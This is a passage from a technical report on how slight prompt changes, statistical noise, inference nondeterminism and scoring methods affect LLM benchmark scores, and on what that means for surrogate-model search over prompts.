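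Purely discrete choices don't seem to be the obstacle for TabPFN. When Han and colleagues used it to select features for classifiers, it was significantly better than the original surrogate on 2 of 12 datasets and no different on the other 10. They suspect that the distance between candidates and tested points matters more, because TabPFN's predictions drift toward the average score far from the data. On each of five problems with 1,000 settings, it did worse than a simpler surrogate, although its predictions had been more accurate in most checks. The simpler surrogate made extreme predictions far from the data, which happened to push the search into new regions.

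Their comparisons don't include a random forest or TPE, so they don't establish whether TabPFN beats trees. Their most relevant result for a small budget comes from 30 tasks that involved choosing a soft robot's body plan. When TabPFN started with 20 tested designs and received more as the search went on, it won 9 tasks and lost 20 to a method that copies what worked for similar designs. When it had all 100 to 300 tests from the start, it won 19 and lost 9. An evaluator who starts with 10 tests and stops at 40 has far less data than TabPFN had when it won.

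## How much does performance change when a prompt changes slightly?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's performance when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. It can be under 2 points, as with GPT-5 on law-school admission questions, or as much as 95 points, as with the small model Llama-3.1-8B on a simple lookup task when a single character changed.

Studies of prompt sensitivity report a wide spread of scores, scores that can't be predicted from the text, and rankings of models that change with the wording. People often conflate these findings, but they are independent. Suppose ten wordings that include a solved example score 80%, and ten without one score 40%. The spread is 40 points, yet a decision tree can predict every score with one split. If twenty wordings instead score between 58% and 64% with no pattern, the spread is small, but a surrogate can't predict the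 differences. A change in ranking matters to someone comparing models, but not to an evaluator searching for one model's best prompt. Of the three, only predictability determines whether a surrogate works, but most studies measure the spread.

### Studies from 2021 to 2024

The early results come from models that are now far behind the frontier. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that small changes in phrasing or answer labels shifted performance by up to 30%, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Part of the cause was a bias toward certain answers, such as the last one in the examples. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), explains the remedy Zhao and colleagues proposed, contextual calibration. Suppose a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative. When the researcher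 replaces the review with "N/A", the model still gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, which can only come from the prompt. If a real review then gets 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", dividing by 0.8 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.37 and 0.63, so the answer becomes "negative".

Lu and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the examples in a prompt could also change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model was often not the best for another. Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) later found that order mattered much less in models that could take in hundreds of examples.

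Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread method varies only a prompt's separators, capitalization and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, though typical gaps were smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million evaluated instances, and found that the choice of paraphrase also changed how the models ranked.

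Cao and colleagues (2024) reported a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with a worst score of 9.38%. The larger model wasn't more consistent, as the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion one. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, adds that the worst prompts were often unpredictable, which matters more for a surrogate than the size of the gap. But Cao and colleagues' benchmark works request by request, so the 45 points probably compare the best and worst wording of each request separately. If so, no single style of prompt necessarily scores as low as 9%.

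### One character between the examples

Multiple-choice benchmarks usually show the model a few solved questions before the real one, separated by something like a new line or a comma. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators with four open models and GPT-4o, keeping the questions and examples the same. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst separators on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

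| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

(Su and colleagues' summary gives 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but their full results include a lower score for the dollar sign.)

Each of these gaps is the difference between the highest and lowest of 30 scores, so it exaggerates the typical effect. GPT-4o scored 33% with the question mark, 49% with the colon, and between 61% and 79% with the other 28 separators. The standard deviation of its 30 scores was 8.8 points. For the open models on MMLU, the standard deviation was between 3.7 and 6.0 points.

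For an evaluator who wants the highest score, it also matters whether the outlier is a bad separator or a good one:

| Model and benchmark | All 30 separators | Without the worst | Without the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 45.6 | 29.7 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CommonsenseQA | 16.4 | 2.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ARC-Challenge | 10.5 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 18.3 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

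On CommonsenseQA, Gemma's gap comes almost entirely from the question mark, and a search wastes at most one test by trying that separator. On ARC-Challenge, the new line gives 70% and the other 29 separators give between 59% and 62%. Ten separators picked at random include the new line one time in three, and nothing in the scores of the others suggests that it's better. Prior knowledge does help. The new line made up 67% of the separators that Su and colleagues counted in a public instruction-tuning dataset, and it is one of the two they recommend.

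The simple categorical kernels can't distinguish between untested separators, and scores from another model don't reliably predict how well each will work. The exclamation mark was the best separator on MMLU for three of the four open models but the third worst for GPT-4o. The hash sign was third best for GPT-4o and second worst for Qwen. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because Su and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's answer probabilities and graded the text it wrote.

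They also found that adding a line to the prompt that names the separator raised average scores. On CommonsenseQA, the average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. But the gap between the best and worst separators widened from 29 to 46 points, because the line helped some separators far more than others. The underscore gained 4 points, while the percent sign gained 50 and went from fourth worst to best. The overlap kernel would not capture this interaction between two small parts of a prompt.

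One model's score hardly changed with the separator. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with all 30 separators. There are no scores for the same model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning removed the sensitivity. If it did, finding the best separator would matter before fine-tuning but barely afterwards.

### Rewording the whole instruction

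In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested many more wordings: 132,000. They started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each instruction ten times, twice for each of five strategies: paraphrasing, adding irrelevant background, changing the style, adding vague or conditional language, and adding typos and formatting errors. Qwen-plus then answered every version, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

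For each instruction, they computed the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. Across instructions, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{mean} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70.$$

Xie and colleagues conclude that prompts with higher average scores are more stable, and they call this relationship a scaling law. An instruction whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points has an expected mean of 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 has an expected mean of 72.

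The result doesn't help an evaluator choose between wordings for the same task. Each data point is a different task with all 11 wordings pooled, and an easy task gets high scores whatever the wording. A single low score also lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. For example, ten scores of 90 and one of 30 have a mean of 84.5 and a standard deviation of 17.

The link between mean and standard deviation may also be weak for most instructions. Xie and colleagues split the instructions at the median of each measure, and 3,247 had both a high mean and a low standard deviation. We would expect 3,000 if the two measures were unrelated, and about 4,900 if both followed a normal distribution with an $R^2$ of 0.70. So a minority of instructions with very bad scores probably produces much of the fit. Xie and colleagues also told the judge to use the whole scale and to give different scores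 to answers that differed only subtly, which can widen the spread.

They then built an agent that rewrites prompts with more technical terms and more explicit directions, and compared its prompts with the originals on 2,000 samples per type of task. In coding, the judge's average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2, and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. An evaluator who wants the best possible score would do worse with the rewritten creative-writing prompts, since one standard deviation above the average is 77 for them and 88 for the originals.

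Alkaeed's study of medical questions found smaller changes than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, models often break down when someone reorders a sentence. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a large set of medical multiple-choice questions. Replacing medical terms with synonyms lowered GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses from 99.2% to 96.1%, and restructuring the sentences lowered it to 94.2%. Across all five models and four measures, the drops were between 2 and 8 points. With 100 questions, a drop of 5 points is about five questions. The measures covered similarity to a reference text, valid responses and following instructions, so they don't show how often a rewording produced a wrong diagnosis.

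### Frontier and reasoning models

There are few results for recent frontier models, and they conflict. The most reassuring come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested eight models on the American law-school admission test. Each model answered 1,037 questions with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed structure or format. No model's scores differed significantly between the three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the tests also showed that every difference was within 2 points. The frontier models scored 97% to 99%, so a better prompt could hardly have raised their scores, but a prompt could still have lowered them, and none did. The small models had lower and noisier scores, and the tests couldn't establish that the prompts were equivalent for them.

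*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the premises of a logic problem changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Accuracy changed more when the text changed more, which is the pattern a surrogate model needs. But some of the rewriting used converse phrasing, such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B", which may also make the problem harder.

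*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model's answers stay consistent when the logical form of a question changes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent across all versions for only 86.6% of 350 questions, and GPT-5.4-mini for 60.3%. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but did not change GPT-5.4's. Putting a sentence into the passive voice was the easiest change for most models, so the failures came mainly from changes to the logical form.

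An evaluator who used only one prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4 on legal questions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, with a standard prompt containing solved examples, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the correct share of about half. This error resembles the answer bias that Zhao and colleagues corrected in 2021. An evaluator can often spot such an error by counting the answers from one test, without a surrogate model.

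The studies also differ in what they count as a slight change. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompt variants for reasoning questions. One only puts the instruction before the question. Another adds three solved examples, and a third tells the model to think step by step and gives it 256 tokens (short pieces of text) for this. Those last two changes may have large effects because they give the model new information or more room to work. It makes more sense to treat them as separate settings in the search than as noise around one prompt.

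All these experiments use questions that a model answers in a single response, not long tasks that an agent works through with tools. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples but may still be sensitive to phrasing, output format, available tools and the set-up of an agent. The large differences between scaffolds on CORE-Bench fit this view, but replacing a scaffold is a much bigger change than rewording a prompt.

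### Individual questions change more than the total

Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers and leave the total score almost the same. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, when distracting statements were present, GPT-5-mini got 14.8% of problems wrong that it had solved before, and solved 14.6% that it had got wrong. Almost a third of its results changed, but its accuracy moved by only 0.2 points.

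Sadrieh measures how much of the sensitivity is of this kind. Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on question $j$ with wording $l$, and let there be $m$ questions. The global span is the gap between the best and worst wording over the whole test, and the local span is the average gap for a single question:

$$\text{global} = \max_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl} - \min_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl}, \qquad \text{local} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \big(\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}\big).$$

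The interaction fraction is $1 - \text{global}/\text{local}$. Suppose a model answers four questions under two wordings of a prompt. It gets only questions 1 and 2 right with the first wording, and only questions 3 and 4 right with the second. Both wordings score 50%, so the global span is 0. Whether the model gets each question right depends on the wording, so the local span is 100 points and the interaction fraction is 1. If the model instead got all four questions right with one wording and none right with the other, both spans would be 100 points and the fraction would be 0.

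Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets with 5 to 15 human-written templates each. The average interaction fraction was 54%. It was above 70% on several datasets but only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. It was lower for the larger of the two Qwen models (41% versus 66%) and the larger of the two Llama models (53% versus 57%).

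Sadrieh concludes that comparing the best and worst templates misses more than half of the sensitivity. This is a problem for someone who relies on individual answers, such as a doctor. It is less of a problem for an evaluator who wants the highest total score, because more than half of the variation cancels out in the total and the surrogate doesn't have to predict it. But the cancellation is imperfect with few tasks. If two equally good wordings differed on 29% of questions, as in the GPT-5-mini example, the difference between their scores on 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points.

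### Rankings that depend on the wording

Su and colleagues claim that changing the separator alone can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU results don't support this for every model. When the three smaller open models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with the other 5, and Llama-3.1-8B with none. Llama could come first only if the models used different separators.

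Rankings of the newest models change too. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel a model's written answers are, and tests one baseline prompt and five rewordings, with ten answers per model for each rewording. Among Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with two of the six wordings, ties for the lead with another, and is third with two more. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranges from 2.13 to 5.07. Across all pairs of wordings, the rank correlation between the models' scores has a median of 0.75 and goes as low as 0.58. Novelty is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer, and ten answers are few, so chance may account for some of these changes.

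*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) has models calculate how electricity flows through a grid. The same change of prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. If an evaluator reuses an older model's scores in a surrogate to save tests on a new model, the surrogate could favor a format that makes the new model worse.

### Why small changes can have large effects

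One explanation is that formatting affects which parts of the prompt the model uses. Su and colleagues tested this with a lookup task, in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model must return the value for one key. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Scores measuring attention to the correct key were 25% higher with a new line than with a space. This explains how a separator can matter in a task that depends on finding the right example, but not why the best separator differs between models.

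Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical account. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it in each of its layers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the correct next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the model as a linear function near $h_0$:

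$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ measures how fast the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than the product of two lengths:

$$\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

This works like a Lipschitz bound, with the gradient as the constant and the distance between hidden states as the distance between prompts. If the gradient times the distance is 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%. If it is 5, one can be up to 148 times the other, so the bound rules out very little.

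Liu and Chu then measured both lengths in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models don't group prompts by meaning and so can't guarantee similar answers. Within each model family, models with a larger bound were more sensitive to the prompt on an existing measure.

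The account has gaps. A large upper bound on the difference doesn't mean the difference is large. The linear approximation holds only for small distances, and a distance of 70 may be far too large, as Liu and Chu partly acknowledge. They also scaled every vector to the same length when comparing the pictures but used raw distances for the prompts, and raw distances can grow just because the hidden states get larger. In another experiment, sensitivity fell when they forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, but this is close to true by construction, since equal states tend to lead to equal outputs.

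Their comparison of different kinds of change is more useful for a surrogate. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, typos moved the hidden state furthest, then stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, then synonyms. Reordering tokens also moved it further than replacing a few of them. A prompt with a typo means the same as the original, so a distance based on meaning could miss the typo's effect. For open models, an evaluator could instead try a kernel on the model's own hidden states.

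Sadrieh looks for the cause in training. When a model trains on several phrasings of the same question, each phrasing produces its own gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. Random directions would produce more conflict, with disagreement on 75% of the parameters for three phrasings and 94% for five.

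The better evidence comes from reducing the conflict, which Sadrieh did with a method called Prompt-TIES. It sets the smallest adjustments to zero, finds the dominant direction for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. Together with a variant that drops adjustments at random, it nearly halved the variance per question in the fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Those models were the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

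All these explanations concern the size of the effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study its direction in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. In one experiment, a model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It judges the same pairs of sentences under a neutral prompt and under prompts that emphasize support, contradiction or uncertainty, and the researchers measure whether each prompt moves the answers toward the label it emphasizes. They also test prompts that ask for evidence before a verdict and prompts that present a question as a comparison. In three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, they report measurable shifts in the models' judgments, their use of evidence and the way their answers relate to supporting facts.

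Such effects would be easier to predict than the effect of a separator. An evaluator could describe each wording by what it emphasizes and give the surrogate those descriptions as settings. The surrogate could then learn from a few tests that asking for evidence first helps, and apply that to untested wordings. But a shift toward answering "contradiction" raises accuracy only on questions where that is the right answer, so a predictable change in behavior doesn't always mean a predictable change in the score.

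## How much of the reported swing is noise or a scoring artifact?

If a model gets half the questions right and ten copies of the same prompt are each tested on a different set of 100 questions, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 15 points. A gap that size between ten different wordings may therefore be due to chance alone. Noise can't explain swings of 40 points on tests with thousands of questions, but some of those swings come from how researchers scored the answers.

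### How far apart identical prompts score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a test of $n$ independent questions that a model passes with probability $p$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of each measured score is 5 points on 100 questions and 1.6 points on 1,000. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it, so the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 3.08 × 5 = 15.4 points on 100 questions and 4.9 points on 1,000. On 100 questions, the best prompt would score about 58% on average, 8 points above its true accuracy.

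The gap grows with the number of prompts, since each new one is another chance of an extreme score:

| Identical prompts tested | Gap in standard errors | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 4.09 | 20.4 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 25.1 | 7.9 |

Gaps that come from real differences between prompts also grow with the number of prompts tried, so we can't directly compare gaps from studies that tried different numbers. If one study reports a gap of 12 points among 5 prompts and another reports 18 points among 30, dividing by the second column gives standard deviations of about 5.2 and 4.4 points, so the model in the first study was more sensitive despite its smaller gap.

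The standard deviation is safer to report than the range, because it doesn't grow systematically with the number of prompts. Converting between the two also assumes roughly normal scores. GPT-4o's 45.6-point gap between the best and worst separators was 5.2 times the standard deviation, when 4.1 times would be typical, because two separators did far worse than the rest.

An evaluator can also subtract the variance of the noise from the variance of the scores. If the scores of several prompts have a standard deviation of 6 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the true scores have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{6^2 - 5^2} \approx 3.3$ points.

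Su and colleagues found gaps of 16 to 46 points on MMLU between the best and worst of 30 separators. If they used all of the benchmark's roughly 14,000 questions, noise alone would produce a gap of less than 2 points.

### Testing every prompt on the same questions

The calculation so far assumes that each prompt is tested on its own set of questions. When all prompts share the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score together, so chance produces smaller gaps between prompts.

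*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. In a case Miller works through, the model's chance of passing a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so one third of the variance is data noise and two thirds is prediction noise. If ten identical prompts are each tested on 100 questions in this case, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 15.4 points when each prompt gets its own questions and 12.6 when they share the same ones, because shared questions give every prompt the same data noise. With shared questions, the gap would be zero if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

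To compare two prompts on the same questions, an evaluator needs the number of questions that only prompt A got right, $b$, and the number that only prompt B got right, $c$. The difference between the scores is $(b - c)/n$, and its paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose prompt A gets 55 of 100 questions right and prompt B gets 45 of the same 100. If we ignore the pairing, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 7 points, so it could easily be luck. If 43 questions were right under both prompts, 12 only under A and 2 only under B, the paired standard error is 3.6 points, and the difference is 2.8 times that. But if 30 questions were right only under A and 20 only under B, the paired standard error is again 7 points and pairing doesn't help.

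The benefit of scoring two prompts on the same questions depends on how strongly their results are correlated. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the error of a paired difference in scores is about as large as the error of one score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, which makes the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores of ten equally good prompts 10.9 points on 100 questions. Two wordings given to the same model may produce more strongly correlated results, which would make the gap smaller.

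Running each question several times also reduces the noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs. For the same number of runs, though, new questions are better than repeats because they reduce both kinds of noise. In Miller's example, 200 questions run once give a standard error of 3.5 points, while 100 questions run twice give 4.1.

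All these formulas assume the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

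Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with three models and two scaffolds. The score of the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. On 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be above 3.4 points, which is enough to produce a 10-point gap between the best and worst of ten identical configurations run on the same tasks.

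The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of this batch affects the order of the additions. The user can't control the batch size because it depends on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is mostly wrong, because the calculations that produce an answer don't depend on which core finishes first.

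Thinking Machines asked an open Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

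Rounding errors matter most when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports significant effects for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible effects near 0 or 1. In a long answer, one changed token can alter everything after it. This is why the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds, and why coding agents often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

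Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If the model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, temperature zero turns each 60% chance into a certain pass and each 40% chance into a certain failure. The variance of a single run doesn't change, but averaging over several runs no longer helps. Temperature zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly from one third to 100%. An evaluator who wants the model's best performance should therefore treat temperature as another setting to search over.

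A perfectly repeatable model would cause another problem for a surrogate. Suppose a model is almost tied between two answers on 20 of 100 questions. At temperature zero, any small rewording may flip some of the 20, and the same flips will recur whenever the evaluator repeats the test. The scores of similar wordings would then differ unpredictably by about 3 points, and repeating the tests would make the difference look like a real effect of the wording.

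### How scoring rules exaggerate prompt sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. GPT-4o rewrote the templates, which differed in their instructions, their option labels and how they asked for the answer. The researchers scored the results both with the usual methods and by having another model judge the responses. The usual method for multiple-choice tests is likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options without checking what it would write. For other tests, software extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one. The judge model was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's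 response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The reported range with the judge is 17 points, which must be an error, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.) The average rank correlation between different templates' orderings of the four open models rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

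Older models gave similar results, so the improvement isn't due to newer models being better at following prompts:

| Model | Usual scoring: mean | Standard deviation | Judge: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.1% | 14.1 | 55.9% | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 3.9 | 62.9% | 1.0 |

Rule-based scoring can also work well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and sensitivity was about as low as with the judge. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the usual scorer counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the correct answer is "50 years".

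The remaining sensitivity has little effect on total scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviations on ARC-Challenge were between 0.4 and 1.1 points. But individual answers still changed. Three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. On average, 73% of questions got the same result under every template, but only 52% did on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ranking of the four open models also still changed on GPQA, where the rank correlation was 0.50 with the judge and 0.15 without. Hua and colleagues never ran the same template twice, so it isn't clear how many of these changes came from the wording.

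Su and colleagues scored the open models by answer probabilities, the method that did worst in Hua and colleagues' tests. Some of the large gaps between separators on those models may therefore shrink if a judge scored the answers, but the templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* didn't vary separators, so this is untested.

More recent audits found scoring errors that are just as large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity model scored 0.3% when its answers had to match exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin correctly. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, better software for extracting the answers raised Claude Opus from 61.0% to 75.1% and GLM-5.2 from 30.5% to 45.0%. Such errors can also make a good technique look bad. Thirty-three of the contest's teams asked the model to reason step by step, which lowered scores on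 average, partly because the extra text made the answers harder to extract.

Answer extraction fails more often for some models than for others. *ABCD* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main extraction rules worked on about 98% of most models' answers. For two DeepSeek models, the strictest rule worked on only 70 to 80% of answers.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal a scoring error, because the same prompt wording tends to produce the same answer format, which the scoring software can't read. A surrogate model would then learn which wordings suit the scoring software. Evaluators can check for this without new model runs by saving the answers and scoring them again with another method.

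### How much the judge adds

If a judge replaces the scoring software, the question becomes how sensitive the judge is to the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), written partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions, and also repeated each instruction word for word. The repeats show how often a judge disagrees with itself by chance, which most studies of prompt sensitivity leave out.

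| Task | Extra disagreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a summary the same coherence rating 91.6% of the time when the instruction was identical, but 73.6% of the time when it was reworded. Only the first two effects were clearly above the researchers' threshold of 2 points after they allowed for similarities between models from the same company. The researchers also had no independent check that the paired instructions meant exactly the same thing.

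Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it was given the correct answer, and replacing it with another model made little difference to most results. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. Using a single judge with fixed instructions avoids the effect of rewording them, but the search could still favour prompts whose answers that judge scores too generously.

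### Noise in the kernel matrix

The search example left out the noise term $\sigma_n^2$ on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and the surrogate predicted 47.5% for a configuration that had a correlation of 0.75 with one that scored 50%. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.49 times the standard deviation across configurations. Adding the square of 0.49 raises the diagonal entry from 1 to 1.24 and lowers the prediction to 46.0%, closer to the average of 40%. The surrogate's estimate for the tested configuration also falls, from 50% to 48.1%, because part of a high score is probably luck.

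Standard software uses one noise level for all configurations, but the noise of a pass rate depends on the rate and on the number of tasks. The diagonal should instead be

$$K = k(X, X) + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_N^2), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}.$$

With 100 tasks, the noise is 4.9 points at a pass rate of 40% and 2.2 points at 95%. Fixing the noise at 4.9 points would make its variance five times too large for the best configurations, so the surrogate would put too little weight on the scores that matter most. The error is worse if the search drops weak candidates early, as SMAC does, because a candidate that has solved 2 of 5 tasks has a noise of 22 points.

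The formula also fails when a candidate passes or fails every task. If it fails its first three, the estimated pass rate and noise are both 0, and the surrogate treats the score as exact. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure when estimating $p_i$ fixes this and gives a noise of 23 points. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) offers a more general method for noise that varies across the space, which fits a second Gaussian process to the noise. Pass rates rarely need this, because the formula already accounts for most of the variation in noise. A constant is also good enough if all scores lie between 30% and 70%, where the noise on 100 tasks only varies from 4.6 to 5 points.

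The diagonal term assumes that each score has independent noise, but when configurations share tasks, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. The surrogate can absorb this common shift in its mean, so only the remaining noise belongs on the diagonal. If the results of different configurations have a correlation of 0.5, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points instead of 5.

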